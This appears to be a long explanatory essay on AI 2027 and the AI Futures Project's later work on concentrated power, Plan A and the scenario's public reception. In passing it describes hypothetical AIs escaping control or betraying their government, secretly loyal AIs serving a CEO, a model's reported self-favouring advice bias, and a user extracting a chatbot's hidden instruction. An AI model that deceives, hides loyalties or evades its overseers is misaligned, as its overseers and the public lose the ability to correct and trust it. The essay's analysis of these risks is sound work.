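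*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's rate of research progress has roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's contribution to the research probably explains most of the increase. Mowshowitz puts the speedup several months ahead of AI 2027's timetable, but the comparison is loose because AI 2027's figures for OpenBrain count only progress on algorithms.

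Outsiders know more about Anthropic's research than the public knows about OpenBrain's, but they cannot check much of it. Anthropic gave METR access to private data and let it publish its main conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was allowed to say that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

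Anthropic's explanation gives a reason to doubt that competition will keep AI companies open. Competition encourages a company to release its products, which lets outsiders test them, but close rivals also give it a strong reason to hide its methods. Outsiders would need to study those methods to judge how soon one company might gain a large lead over the others.

Outside review can still produce public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. In the scenario, the public learns of the OpenBrain safety team's concerns about Agent-4 only through a leak. However, METR relied on Anthropic's cooperation, and a company that wanted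 to hide a dangerous project could refuse to give reviewers access.

### Is comfortable oligarchy a disaster?

Alexander, who helped write the slowdown ending, says in *Introducing Plan A* that an uncontrolled leap in AI would probably lead to "oligarchy or extinction". He calls the oligarchy, the outcome closest to the slowdown ending, a permanent techno-oligarchy, although AI 2027 does not say that the committee's power is permanent. This was his own opinion, which he had not asked the AI Futures Project to endorse.

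He doesn't explain at length why an oligarchy that cures diseases and ends poverty would be bad. The slowdown ending suggests two reasons. A few rulers could end the prosperity whenever they liked, and their decisions about space and digital minds could affect far more people than are alive today. Their rule would also be harder to undo, because healthy, rich citizens have less reason to take risks for a constitutional principle and the government has an AI that is very good at calming dissent.

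Harms agrees that the division of power could go "very poorly" even if alignment succeeds, but he worries that the arrangement would be unstable. He cannot see what would hold it together when countries distrust each other, citizens fear oligarchy and some people call owning AIs slavery. If he is right, the committee may not last. That could be good if Congress replaced it, but the committee's members could also fight each other for command of a superintelligence.

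Harms also wonders how people concerned about AI welfare would feel about Safer-1, which is "trapped" while researchers read its thoughts. If such systems can suffer, they may not share the comfort that humans enjoy in 2029.

### Is it still far better than extinction?

Kokotajlo and colleagues defend the slowdown ending only as better than the race ending, and they think democratic institutions might eventually regain control. Harms also treats extinction as the more important concern. He opens his essay by complaining that coverage of AI 2027 buries its most important claim, that everyone may soon be dead, and he gives the division of power one sentence near the end.

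It is hard to dispute that an oligarchy is better than extinction, since people living under an oligarchy can still hope to change it. But this does not settle how much extra risk of extinction people should accept to avoid an oligarchy. Governments may face that choice when they decide whether to merge their AI companies.

The tradeoff between extinction risk and concentrated power can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose a single national project would bring a 20% chance of extinction and an 80% chance of committee rule, while several independent companies would bring a 40% chance of extinction and a 60% chance of a democratic future. If extinction is worth 0 and the democratic future is worth 100, the expected value of relying on independent companies is 60. The national project is then better only if committee rule is worth more than 75, since 80% of 75 is 60.

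Suppose that committee rule is worth 50 if it lasts forever and 100 if it soon gives way to democracy. Its expected value reaches 75 only if the chance of giving way is at least 50%. Someone who scored permanent committee rule at 20 would need that chance to be at least about 69%. Someone who scored it at 80 would prefer the national project even if the committee never gave up power. People can therefore agree that extinction is much worse than oligarchy and still disagree about centralisation, because they differ on how bad oligarchy is and how likely it is to end.

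The doubts about plausibility also affect this calculation. The case for accepting a committee assumes that central control makes extinction much less likely. If Harms is right that Agent-4 would escape and that a country that slowed down would be overtaken, a merger would concentrate power without adding much safety. And if releasing models reduces both dangers, as the rival-AIs scenario argues, some policies would avoid the trade-off.

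Alexander rejects the choice between the two endings. He argues that powerful AI would create enough wealth to satisfy nearly everyone, so a slower path agreed with China could avoid both oligarchy and extinction. A defender of the slowdown ending could reply that the plan he supports assumes America makes only good decisions, while AI 2027 tries to forecast what people would do under pressure. The committee looks much worse if his alternative is achievable than if the only realistic alternative is Agent-5.

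### Should anyone call it the good ending?

Kokotajlo and colleagues titled this branch "Slowdown", but people often call it the good ending, which is understandable because everyone dies in the only other ending.

Harms does not object to hopeful scenarios and has written one himself, but he thinks authors need to label them clearly. He worries that readers will overestimate how likely the slowdown ending is. Calling it the "good" ending could also mislead them about how desirable it is, because the word covers the committee as well as the cures and the end of poverty. A reader might conclude that rule by executives and officials is acceptable in exchange for safety, or even part of what makes the AI safe. That conclusion would most benefit the executives and officials who would sit on such a committee.

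Some people also fear that AI 2027 could help bring about the future it describes. Harms replies that forecasters should say what they believe, and that a frightening forecast can help people see together why racing is a bad strategy. This reply works well for the race ending, which nobody would want to imitate, but less well for the slowdown ending, because Kokotajlo and colleagues already believed that many people at leading AI companies were aiming for something like it.

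Gatlen asked which parts of AI 2027 its authors included because they believed them and which because influential people might read them, though he was inclined to think the scenario closely matched their true beliefs. If so, the mild committee in the slowdown ending was an honest guess about how people might keep control of AI. Alexander's phrase "oligarchy or extinction" describes the scenario's two endings without making either sound like a goal.

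## How have the authors' views on concentrated power developed?

In April 2025, Alexander published *My Takeaways From AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, listing what he had learned from working on the scenario. The post has headings for cyberwarfare, open-source AI, fast automation and persuasion, but none for concentration of power. By July 2026, his colleagues at the AI Futures Project ranked concentrated power second among the dangers of superintelligence and had written a detailed plan to reduce it.

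AI 2027 already had an appendix on power grabs in 2025, so the missing heading in Alexander's list of his own changes of mind does not show that the team ignored the subject. But the team's later writing condemns rule by a small group more openly and proposes an alternative to the Oversight Committee.

### Ten people and ten minds

Alexander comes closest to discussing concentrated power under the heading "Ten people on the inside", a phrase he took from a LessWrong post. He argues that if AI progresses as fast as in the scenario, there will be no time for a grassroots campaign or new safety laws, so whether the AI is safe will depend on a company's leaders, its alignment team and how willing ordinary employees are to revolt. He worries about whether these people will build a safe AI, but says little about what they might do with one that obeyed them.

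He suggests two remedies. First, safety-minded people should join AI companies instead of quitting them, although he warns that he had not checked this advice with experts. Following it would change who the insiders are without reducing their power. Second, companies should publish safety cases, which are documents arguing that a system is safe enough to use. Hundreds of people could then examine plans that only tens see now.

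The team argued about whether to include superhuman persuasion and weakly predicted that it is possible. Alexander reasons that the most charismatic people are rare extremes, like the fastest sprinters, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they had already reached the natural limit. He says that whoever controlled an AI more persuasive than any human would have "unprecedented political power". More hopefully, he suggests that if ordinary people had AIs that could forecast better than any expert, the AIs might warn them of "technofeudalism" and agree on how to prevent it.

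In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo also arrived at the number ten, but he was counting AIs. He imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of its one to three smartest models, so that about ten minds would decide almost everything. He said that "right now, nobody" chooses the values of those minds, because developers have not learned how to specify them.

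Kokotajlo's answer explains why the team usually discusses misalignment first. If a chief executive cannot align an AI, the AI holds the power, even if he believes he commands it.

### The chief executive who takes over

In October 2025 the AI Futures Project published *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), a story about a single human ruler. It assumes that OpenBrain has solved alignment and that its chief executive is hungry for power. Kastner wrote it during a research training programme and drew heavily on Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, who also gave feedback on the story. The story therefore develops their argument in more detail but is not independent evidence for it.

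It was meant to fill a gap in AI 2027, where no chief executive ends up ruling alone. The AI Futures Project nevertheless considered rule by a chief executive "all-too-plausible". It added that the extreme consolidation of power in the Oversight Committee was a "less-than-desirable" part of the slowdown ending. This criticizes the committee more directly than the general disclaimer in AI 2027 does.

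The story opens in July 2027, three months before the White House creates the committee in AI 2027. OpenBrain's chief executive secretly makes the company's AIs loyal to himself. Their political influence then makes him the effective ruler of the world, while government institutions survive but decide little. The resulting world may be peaceful and technologically advanced, but nobody can hold him to account. The proposed safeguards are oversight by several parties, published Specs and an end to unmonitored access to the most advanced systems.

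Kastner leaves readers to judge how dubious it is to assume that the chief executive is power-hungry. In the LessWrong version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, he calls the plot one of a few plausible stories that seem about equally likely to him.

One LessWrong reader, commenting on the same story, doubted that subtle political manipulation could achieve so much. He guessed that it would multiply the odds of a chief executive becoming dictator by at most ten, and he thought those odds were already very low. He had little confidence in this guess, because it depends on how far someone can shift politics by, say, manipulating social media. His doubt applies only to the political route to power, not the military one.

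Kokotajlo welcomed the story in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog and suggested several variants. The usurper could be the President, or a small group like the Oversight Committee could split into warring factions. The company's leaders could know about the AIs' loyalties, since no law required companies to publish a Spec or even to have one. The usurper could settle for something milder than full loyalty, such as privileged access or a slightly biased Spec. He also asked whether the plot would still work if the company had good internal security, or if there were two or three equally capable companies and only some had power-hungry leaders.

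These variants cover much of what AI 2027 leaves out. In that scenario, committee members fantasise about seizing power but never fight over it, and the President never tries to take personal command of the AIs. The project's later scenario about rival AIs explored evenly matched companies, but its main villain was a misaligned AI.

Another reader asked whether developers might find it easier to align a superintelligence to one person than to a complicated set of values. The team replied that this would be a bad outcome and would not avoid the hard part of the technical problem, because nobody knows how to align a superintelligence to one person either. In the same discussion, the team named loss of control and concentration of power as the two outcomes humanity must avoid before it can think about how to organise society fairly.

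### A recommendation for 2040

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A* on 9 July 2026. Kokotajlo, Larsen, Lifland and Dean wrote it with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. Alexander contributed less than he had to AI 2027 and is not a listed author. He explains in *Introducing Plan A* that this was partly so that he could discuss the plan more freely.

In the new scenario, superintelligence is on course to arrive in 2030, but the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race for it. Companies then advance slowly, pause in the mid-2030s when AI is about as good as the top human experts, and build superintelligence in 2040. The authors recommend this deal but do not expect it to happen. The later part of the story is their forecast of what would follow if governments took their advice.

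This mixture has confused some readers. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped improve the plan, complained that he could not easily tell which events the authors wanted and which they had included for realism. This matters for questions of power because if smaller countries have little say in the deal, for example, readers need to know whether the authors approve or are merely being realistic.

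The introduction to AI 2040 also describes the earlier scenario in harsher terms than the scenario itself used, saying that it predicted either extinction or "irreversible concentration of power". The authors now write that even if companies align their AIs, a tiny group or a single person will control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months, and that the AIs will offer these people options, some of which amount to taking over the world.

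The authors guess that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind understand this and continue anyway, perhaps because each considers himself a lesser evil than his rivals or Xi Jinping. In the scenario, the committee members who dream of power in November 2027 justify themselves in much the same way.

### Second on a list of five

In his July 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo ranks the five problems that worry his team most:

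1. **Loss of control.** AIs pursue goals that nobody meant them to have.
2. **Concentration of power.** A few executives or a president command the superintelligences and choose their values.
3. **World war.** Countries without superintelligence fear conquest or economic ruin and attack before it is too late.
4. **Job loss.** People lose their incomes and much of their political leverage.
5. **Misuse.** Terrorists, criminals or small hostile states use AI, most worryingly to make biological weapons.

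Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not if the present race continues. He also argues that the risk of concentrated power alone gives almost everyone a reason to support a deal, even people who dismiss misalignment. American citizens, soldiers and AI company employees could lose their democracy, while other countries could end up at the mercy of the United States. A president or chief executive who hopes to rule alone should hesitate too, because a rival might win instead.

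He admits that these leaders are the hardest to persuade, since racing might give one of them control of the world. But the plan depends most on their cooperation, because no deal can begin unless a president agrees to it.

Kokotajlo looks for an early sign of the danger in the 2028 election, when he expects most voters to be talking to AIs. Researchers had recently asked Anthropic's model Claude to help choose between a better-paid job and one that the user cared about more. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job when the employer was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and it picked out research that supported this advice. The effect was not large, but a similar bias towards a candidate could add up over millions of conversations, and the company could deny having caused it. The experiment does not show whether Anthropic intended the bias, and outsiders cannot inspect Claude's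 training to find out.

### Four principles

The plan has four principles: buy time, publish nearly all AI research, spread AI widely and make progress reversible. Each would remove something the Oversight Committee's power depends on.

Under Plan A, governments would buy time by banning the rapid cycle in which AIs build ever better AIs. This cycle lets OpenBrain pull far ahead in AI 2027, and the slowdown ending interrupts it for only a few months. Reaching superintelligence under the plan would take about a decade, so voters, legislators and courts would have several chances to object before anyone held overwhelming power.

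The second principle, total research transparency, applies to the data centres where companies train and study new models. Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, companies would still own these centres but would have to open almost all the work inside them to the public. Anyone could see the code, the instructions researchers give to AIs and the AIs' written reasoning. Anyone could also buy computing time there to experiment on unfinished models. Ordinary customers would use separate data centres, where their conversations could stay private.

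Companies would keep a few things closed, mainly the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained AI. A thief who copied them could run the AI. To prevent theft, only about one megabyte per second could leave a research centre, and people would bid for a share of that. Everything that left would go into a free public archive, so a rich bidder could choose what to extract but could not keep it secret.

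The supplement's main reason for transparency is that it would help governments and companies make better decisions. The second is that it would make it harder for them to abuse their power. Kokotajlo compares transparency to food labelling, which lets shoppers read the ingredients instead of trusting a company that calls its food healthy. Similarly, experts could examine how a company trained its AI and judge whether a political bias was deliberate. They could also look for a secret loyalty, or for an order that the AIs obey the President in a constitutional crisis. Kokotajlo thinks inspections by the government alone would not solve the problem, because somebody would still have to watch the government.

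Total research transparency should make it much harder to hide instructions like those in the public version of Safer-4. By contrast, the Oversight Committee's shared logs let members catch each other plotting but do not let citizens do the same to the committee.

This protection has a weakness. Kokotajlo's colleagues acknowledge in the discussion below *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that most of the training data would stay closed, so people could examine it fully only by sending in AIs. Auditors have found signs of hidden loyalties most reliably in training data, so the public would need trustworthy AIs to search it.

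The committee's members also depend on AI assistants, presumably OpenBrain's own, to search their logs. Under Plan A, investigators could use AIs from several competing developers, so a hidden loyalty would go undetected only if all of those AIs missed it.

That protection depends on the third principle, spreading AI widely. The authors want dozens of companies across many countries to catch up with the leaders. They expect this to follow largely from the first two principles, because rivals can copy published methods and slower progress gives them time to do so. A company would also gain less from racing to find a better method if everyone could see it at once. The slowdown ending, by contrast, merges the American projects.

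In AI 2040, however, the United States gives up its lead in methods but keeps its lead in chips, so spreading AI widely would prevent a monopoly without making countries equal. Kokotajlo thinks negotiators could reach a different arrangement on chips.

The last principle covers what happens if the deal collapses. By 2033 the world would have many more chips than in 2029, so a project that broke away might reach superintelligence in about a month instead of a year. One company could do this without anyone else knowing. The authors therefore want the United States and China to be able to destroy each other's new data centres. The chips could stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. Alternatively, each side could build in a third country close to its rival. For example, American centres could go in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

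Plan A lets people back out by destroying data centres, although that would be expensive. Destroying them would not erase published research, so a new race could start with better methods than the old one. In the slowdown ending, people cannot back out, because Consensus-1 enforces the treaty whatever they later order.

The plan also includes measures to help ordinary people keep some influence. Governments would sell permits for computing power and robots and pay the proceeds to citizens. The payment would start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million by 2035, adjusted for falling prices. People would have honest AI advisers to warn them if they were losing power, whereas the citizens' adviser in AI 2027's slowdown ending avoids certain topics. Countries could also agree not to build extremely persuasive AIs.

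In the scenario, voters use reliable lie detectors to question politicians about their past and their plans. Kokotajlo accepts that this could go badly wrong, because a ruler could use the same machines to find whistleblowers. He still opposes a ban, since a government might build them in secret and become their only user. He thinks it would be safer if independent companies in many countries developed them and built up a reputation for honesty.

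Around 2040, once researchers are very confident that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons. Elected and unelected leaders continue to make everyday policy. According to Alexander, if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch the missiles, the AI in charge of them would refuse. This would restrain rulers more firmly than any of the committee's rules, but would also be the hardest step to reverse if the AIs turned out to have the wrong values.

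### Would governments force companies to open up?

AI companies treat their training methods as some of their most valuable secrets. Kokotajlo expects them to dislike the plan and says it is unrealistic to hope they would publish everything voluntarily, but he thinks the American and Chinese governments could compel them to do so. He cites the Trump administration, which opposed AI regulation before the fight over Fable, as evidence that governments can change course quickly.

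But that fight ended within weeks, whereas Plan A would require governments to make companies give away their secrets for years. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a METR employee supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order". It would mean taking extremely valuable property from the world's most powerful companies and surrendering much of America's lead over China. The employee expects a more limited system, with outside auditors.

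Some people in the industry like parts of the plan. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Boaz Barak of OpenAI, who praised its push for transparency and wide access as an alternative to keeping the best models for companies, governments and chosen partners. Barak's approval does not mean OpenAI would agree to the plan.

Kokotajlo would be "very happy" with several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the underlying records. But he objects that the public would have to trust them to be competent and to resist corruption by companies and governments. The auditors would also be unable to discuss what they saw with outside experts.

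In the exchange about Krier, Kokotajlo's colleagues go further and call total transparency "NOT a load bearing part" of the plan. Their claim is more convincing for the slowdown than for the concentration of power. American and Chinese inspectors could verify a slowdown without publishing anything, but each government might willingly overlook a hidden loyalty that served its own leader. Kokotajlo himself ranks transparency as the plan's second most important element, after avoiding a rapid leap in AI.

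The authors' estimates of the chance that governments will adopt Plan A or something like it range from 5% to 20%. Even if governments do adopt it, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% and compares the plan to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". Together, these figures imply a roughly 4% to 17% chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe. These are rough guesses, and governments could also avoid catastrophe another way. But the authors clearly regard Plan A as the least bad plan they know of, and expect something worse to happen.

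Kokotajlo is sympathetic to a complete shutdown of AI development, which would also spare people a decade of bewildering change. But he fears it would not last, because a new president could abandon it before anyone had solved the underlying problems. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers the shutdown. He expects people who rely on AIs for alignment research to settle on wrong answers, but he thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

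### Would many companies simply form a larger oligarchy?

Kokotajlo accepts that having several companies is not enough to prevent concentrated power, since their heads could join with a few presidents and rule together. He answers that transparency would let everyone else watch what they did with their AIs. He says power would be less concentrated under Plan A than under the alternatives he considers, but he doesn't claim that it would be less concentrated than today.

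A public that can watch its rulers might also still be unable to remove them or vote on their decisions. Alexander describes countries other than the United States and China as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", who follow the rules in return for access to AI, data centres and a share of the wealth. They would be richer and better informed than America's allies are in AI 2027, but the United States and China could still overrule them.

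*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on LessWrong, welcomes the plan's transparency and wider access but objects that the deal has no decision procedures. The Oversight Committee's voting rules in AI 2027 have a similar gap. Kokotajlo admits that his team "sort of handwave" over the negotiations and how much power each country ends up with. Governments would have to settle these matters before they could decide, for example, when to let companies build more capable AI.

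A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised the possibility that the American government would take over the AI companies. The Defense Production Act offers a legal basis, many voters dislike the companies, and a candidate who promised a takeover would have a simpler message than one who promised a treaty. The reader also doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The soft nationalisation in AI 2027 shows how such a takeover could begin.

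### Who would control the enforcers?

To enforce the deal, governments would have to find nearly all the world's AI chips, inspect data centres, and limit research and the number of robots. Alexander reports that the team thinks they could locate 98.5% of existing chips. The policy researcher Séb Krier criticised the plan as central planning and "de facto" nationalisation.

*Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* says that the team proposes no global planner. Each country would regulate its own companies, and tradable permits would leave many decisions to the market. The team later softened the post's angry tone and withdrew two of its complaints about misrepresentation. It also conceded that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, which is "a genuine downside" for anyone who expects them to use the power badly. One critic said the plan still sounded like nationalisation in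 practice.

Mowshowitz does not endorse Plan A, but he rejects the charge that its controls on computing power amount to authoritarian rule. He argues that large dangers often require burdensome restrictions and that the authors try hard to limit them. Alexander, for example, wants to finish the alignment work before chips and methods improve enough for people to train dangerous AI on ordinary research equipment, because preventing that might require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". A longer pause would give researchers more time for alignment, but governments might need more intrusive powers to maintain it.

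The interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked Kokotajlo whether transparency would stop a president who wanted to become a dictator. "I don't think it's enough," he replied. He said people might see exactly what the president was doing and still be unable to prevent it. He suggested that the law giving the government power over AI should also let the Supreme Court or a congressional committee oversee the president's decisions, but he had not worked out the details.

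Such checks may become urgent sooner than the plan assumes. After reading Ngo's criticism, Kokotajlo said he might recommend that the United States regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal with China. It could, for example, make them use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research and training. The American government would then gain new authority over AI before any Chinese inspectors arrived or companies published their methods. Until then, Congress and the courts would be the main checks on the President, although AI 2027 assumes neither can act fast enough to restrain OpenBrain.

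## What did the public and politicians take from the scenario?

AI 2027 reached more people than its authors expected. Lifland told Daniel Filan in episode 50 of AXRP (2026) that the response was at about the 90th percentile of his expectations. Much of the audience heard about the scenario from a podcast or a video. These podcasts and videos covered at length how a misaligned AI could kill everyone, but most spent less time on who might control an obedient AI.

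### How many people did it reach?

Kokotajlo and colleagues counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Rodriguez wrote in the introduction to her 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo that over a million people had read the scenario in that time. The number of readers is probably lower, since many visitors to a long web page leave before the end.

Team members also appeared on the *New York Times* technology podcast *Hard Fork*, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck's show and the national security podcast *Lawfare*. They gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

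The scenario reached its largest known audience through *We're Not Ready for Superintelligence*, a video that 80,000 Hours released on 9 July 2025. In it, Aric Floyd retells the scenario in a little over half an hour. The makers had expected between 15,000 and 50,000 views. By December the video had 8.9 million, according to 80,000 Hours, and it passed 10 million shortly before Messinger and Floyd (2026) published *New Video* in March. A BBC World Service film about AI 2027 also did unusually well for the BBC, which suggests that the subject itself attracts viewers.

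These totals overstate how much people absorbed. By December, viewers had watched the 80,000 Hours video for 1.4 million hours, an average of about nine and a half minutes per view. Its makers say they lack good data on who is watching and whether it changes what viewers do.

### The Patel interview

Kokotajlo and Alexander discussed AI 2027 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, released the day they published the scenario. Kokotajlo described the Oversight Committee as a truce between the White House, which can threaten to take control of the company under the Defense Production Act, and the chief executive, who can threaten to fight back in court and in public. Instead, they agree to share control through the committee, which votes on questions such as which goals to give a superintelligence.

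Patel asked whether it was good that the President and the companies were on the same side. Kokotajlo thought it was bad. He said the powerful people involved would have to share power among themselves, then spread it through the government and bring in Congress, or the result would be a "horrifying dictatorship or oligarchy".

Alexander put his probability of doom at about 20%, compared with Kokotajlo's 70%. A listener who remembered only these percentages would miss Alexander's caveat that his figure did not include oligarchy, and that the 80% in which people survive therefore contains many outcomes he would be unhappy with.

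Patel then argued against nationalising AI companies. He recalled that people in the AI safety community were among the first to take COVID-19 seriously, but that some also called for strict lockdowns, which he thought they might now regret. He expected nationalisation to be the equivalent mistake with AI. He argued that national security officials would probably care more about beating China than about keeping an AI's reasoning readable, so people who cared about safety would lose influence. He also thought China would be more likely to race if it saw the American government racing.

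Alexander replied that if he expected superintelligence in 2040, he would rely on his general views about government and private industry. But he expected it so soon that he already knew who would be in charge. He saw little difference between an autocratic government agency and an autocratic company, so he compared their leaders, and he thought company leaders had so far sounded slightly more concerned about alignment.

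Three years earlier, Kokotajlo had opposed nationalising AI companies because they took the risks seriously and talked about slowing down when the time came. He had since lost faith in them and now leaned towards government control, though he had little hope that the government would do the right thing.

He had also changed his mind about secrecy. He used to think that a responsible company should hide its research, build up a lead and then use that lead to work on safety. By 2025 he expected that a company with a lead of three or six months would keep going rather than use it for safety. Secrecy would also leave alignment to about ten experts inside one company. He wanted 100 to 500 experts across companies and nonprofits to work on it and share their results.

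Patel next objected that strict safety rules could backfire, because researchers still know so little about alignment. If the government heavily punished any company whose AI wrote that it wanted to take over, the company might train the AI to stop writing this, a mistake researchers call "the most forbidden technique". Kokotajlo, who had worried about the same example, summed up the problem as "the government lacks the expertise and the companies lack the right incentives".

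They found more common ground on transparency. Alexander suggested legal protection for whistleblowers. He was less sure about published safety cases, because he suspected some companies would write a special version for the public. Kokotajlo wanted companies to announce when AIs had taken over their research and to publish their Specs. He noted that OpenAI's published spec mentions high-priority rules the company keeps secret. He guessed these were harmless, perhaps about biological weapons, but he wanted an independent body to check anything a company left out.

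Alexander gave an example of how such openness could work. A user got Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal an instruction not to say anything bad about Musk. After an outcry, xAI said it would remove the instruction.

Patel ended by comparing the forecast to a hash function, a formula whose output changes completely if its input changes slightly. He argued that if small changes to the story lead to very different worlds, governments should avoid drastic steps that make sense in only one version, and nationalisation might be such a step. He preferred to rely on classical liberalism, which emphasises individual freedom and limited government. Both guests agreed, but Alexander expected these principles to be hard to maintain in an arms race.

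This exchange is mostly about whether officials or companies would make AI safer, and less about how either would answer to the public. A small group could control a nationalised project as easily as a private one. Kokotajlo returned to this problem later, when Patel asked how ordinary people should react to superintelligence. He urged them to get involved in politics so that power did not end up with the President or a few chief executives, and he wanted Congress to have a substantial say over the Spec.

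### The Douthat interview

The *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for his podcast in May 2025. The *Times* ran the transcript under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination", followed by a line about readers losing their jobs. In the transcript, reprinted as *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025), Douthat himself suggested that superintelligence might be incompatible with representative democracy. He imagined the experts working with the AIs as a kind of priesthood, sharing power with a few people in Washington.

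Kokotajlo thought the truth was "actually a bit worse than that", because power would not depend on expertise. He expected one to three armies of superintelligences, with power belonging to whoever controlled them. At present that is the chief executive of the company that built the AIs, who can give them any command. He expected the White House to force its way in, producing "something like an oligarchy".

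He did not think this was inevitable. He said that in many countries whoever commands the army rules the country, but that checks and balances in the United States limit what anyone can do with the army. Similar checks could govern AI, with democratic institutions deciding what goals the AIs could have and ordinary people, or at least Congress, able to see what the AIs were doing.

Kokotajlo also told Douthat that AI companies' leaders had discussed these dangers for years. He pointed to emails from Musk's lawsuit, in which OpenAI's founders said they had started the company partly to prevent a dictatorship under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Kokotajlo left OpenAI partly because he thought it was not on track to control superintelligence or to put it under democratic control.

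However, the Oversight Committee never comes up in the interview. Kokotajlo describes the decision about Agent-4 as the company's choice between an easy fix and a thorough one. Douthat then describes the slowdown ending as a world where the American and Chinese AIs both stay aligned, and Kokotajlo does not correct him, although in the scenario China's AI betrays its government. The audience heard a clear warning about oligarchy but little about how one comes about in the scenario.

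### The 80,000 Hours video

The video explains the committee more fully. In Coconote's transcript, *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, Floyd describes who sits on it, asks viewers what they would do as one of its ten members, and reports the vote in each ending. After listing the benefits of the slowdown ending, he points out that the committee still controls Safer-4. He later calls this "a scary and shocking amount of concentration of power".

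He gives the committee's size as fewer than a dozen people, which leaves out the members who join when OpenBrain absorbs its rivals.

The video also includes a critic who doubts that either ending could happen in a working democracy. He thinks the public would refuse to accept them, so people would have to lose their ability to influence events before either could happen.

Many viewers never heard these points, because they come late. Floyd reaches the committee's choice after almost 18 minutes and gives his verdict on its power after 29. The average view lasted nine and a half minutes, so if everyone started at the beginning and skipped nothing, at most about a third of views could have lasted 29 minutes.

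Concentrated power was also not one of the video's main intended messages. In *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context*, Chana Messinger and Floyd wrote that they wanted to convey that superintelligence is plausible, may come soon, could shape the coming decades and is not on track to go well. But in the same post they described the scenario's better outcome as "merely" an unprecedented concentration of power. The video's description, which Video Highlight reproduces, includes the question of whether people are heading for a choice between "a planet controlled by the elite" and one that humans no longer control.

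### Vance and the Senate

Vice President JD Vance appeared on Douthat's podcast later in May 2025, in an episode titled *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*. He said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on", meaning Kokotajlo, and that he was worried about the subject. Two of the episode's eleven chapters are about AI. One covers jobs, and the other, which lasts about four and a half minutes, covers what worries Vance.

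Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, and wondered whether China would pause too or whether Americans would end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under China's influence.

Vance was therefore worried about China's leaders controlling AI. His answer did not address the possibility that a few Americans could hold too much power, even though the President in the scenario sits on the committee.

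In December 2026, Vance warned in a speech at Samford University that AI could in effect make Americans wage slaves in their own country, according to the Russian news site Infox.ru (2026). His warning resembles AI 2027's point that ordinary people could lose their economic leverage. But fears about AI and work are common, so he could easily have got the idea elsewhere.

In his *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, told a subcommittee chaired by Senator Josh Hawley that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to automate AI research. He repeated AI 2027's comparison of the humans in charge to a board of directors. His invitation shows that senators wanted his advice, but it doesn't show what they had learned from the scenario.

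### How much space did concentrated power get?

The table compares the two interviews, the video and Vance's remarks. The times come from published chapter lists, and the page counts come from a 24-page reprint of the Douthat interview.

| Item | Mentions the Oversight Committee? | Space for control by a few people | Space for other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel interview | Yes | Parts of three chapters, including 19 minutes on nationalisation and transparency | About an hour on whether AI could advance so fast and transform science; 12 minutes on China and the US government |
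| Douthat interview | No | About 3 pages | About 4 pages on deceptive AI and extinction, 3 on jobs and 2 on the arms race |
| 80,000 Hours video | Yes | A few remarks, mostly in the last ten minutes | 4 minutes on the race ending; 3 minutes on China's awakening and its theft of Agent-2 |
| Vance on AI 2027 and a pause | No | One remark, about Chinese control | The rest of a short answer about whether to pause |

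Both interviews and the video warn that a few Americans could hold too much power, so the warning reached a large audience. Only the Patel interview discusses at any length what to do about this risk.

These four items are too few to represent all the coverage, and none is an ordinary news report. Kokotajlo is the guest in both interviews, so they partly reflect what he chose to stress. The time or space given to a topic is also a poor measure of what people remember, since a listener may remember one sentence about dictatorship longer than an hour on the speed of AI research.

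### The date in the title

Lifland told Filan that people focused on when AI would arrive more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the title. He was glad that many readers now took seriously the possibility of it happening quickly. But some fixated on the exact year 2027, or were annoyed to learn that it was not the team's median estimate. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of the scenario to prevent this misunderstanding.

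Journalists were also interested in dates. In early 2026 the team published a post, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, in response to several articles about its revised forecasts. Lifland said journalists had also attributed his estimates to Kokotajlo, even though the web page labelled them as Lifland's.

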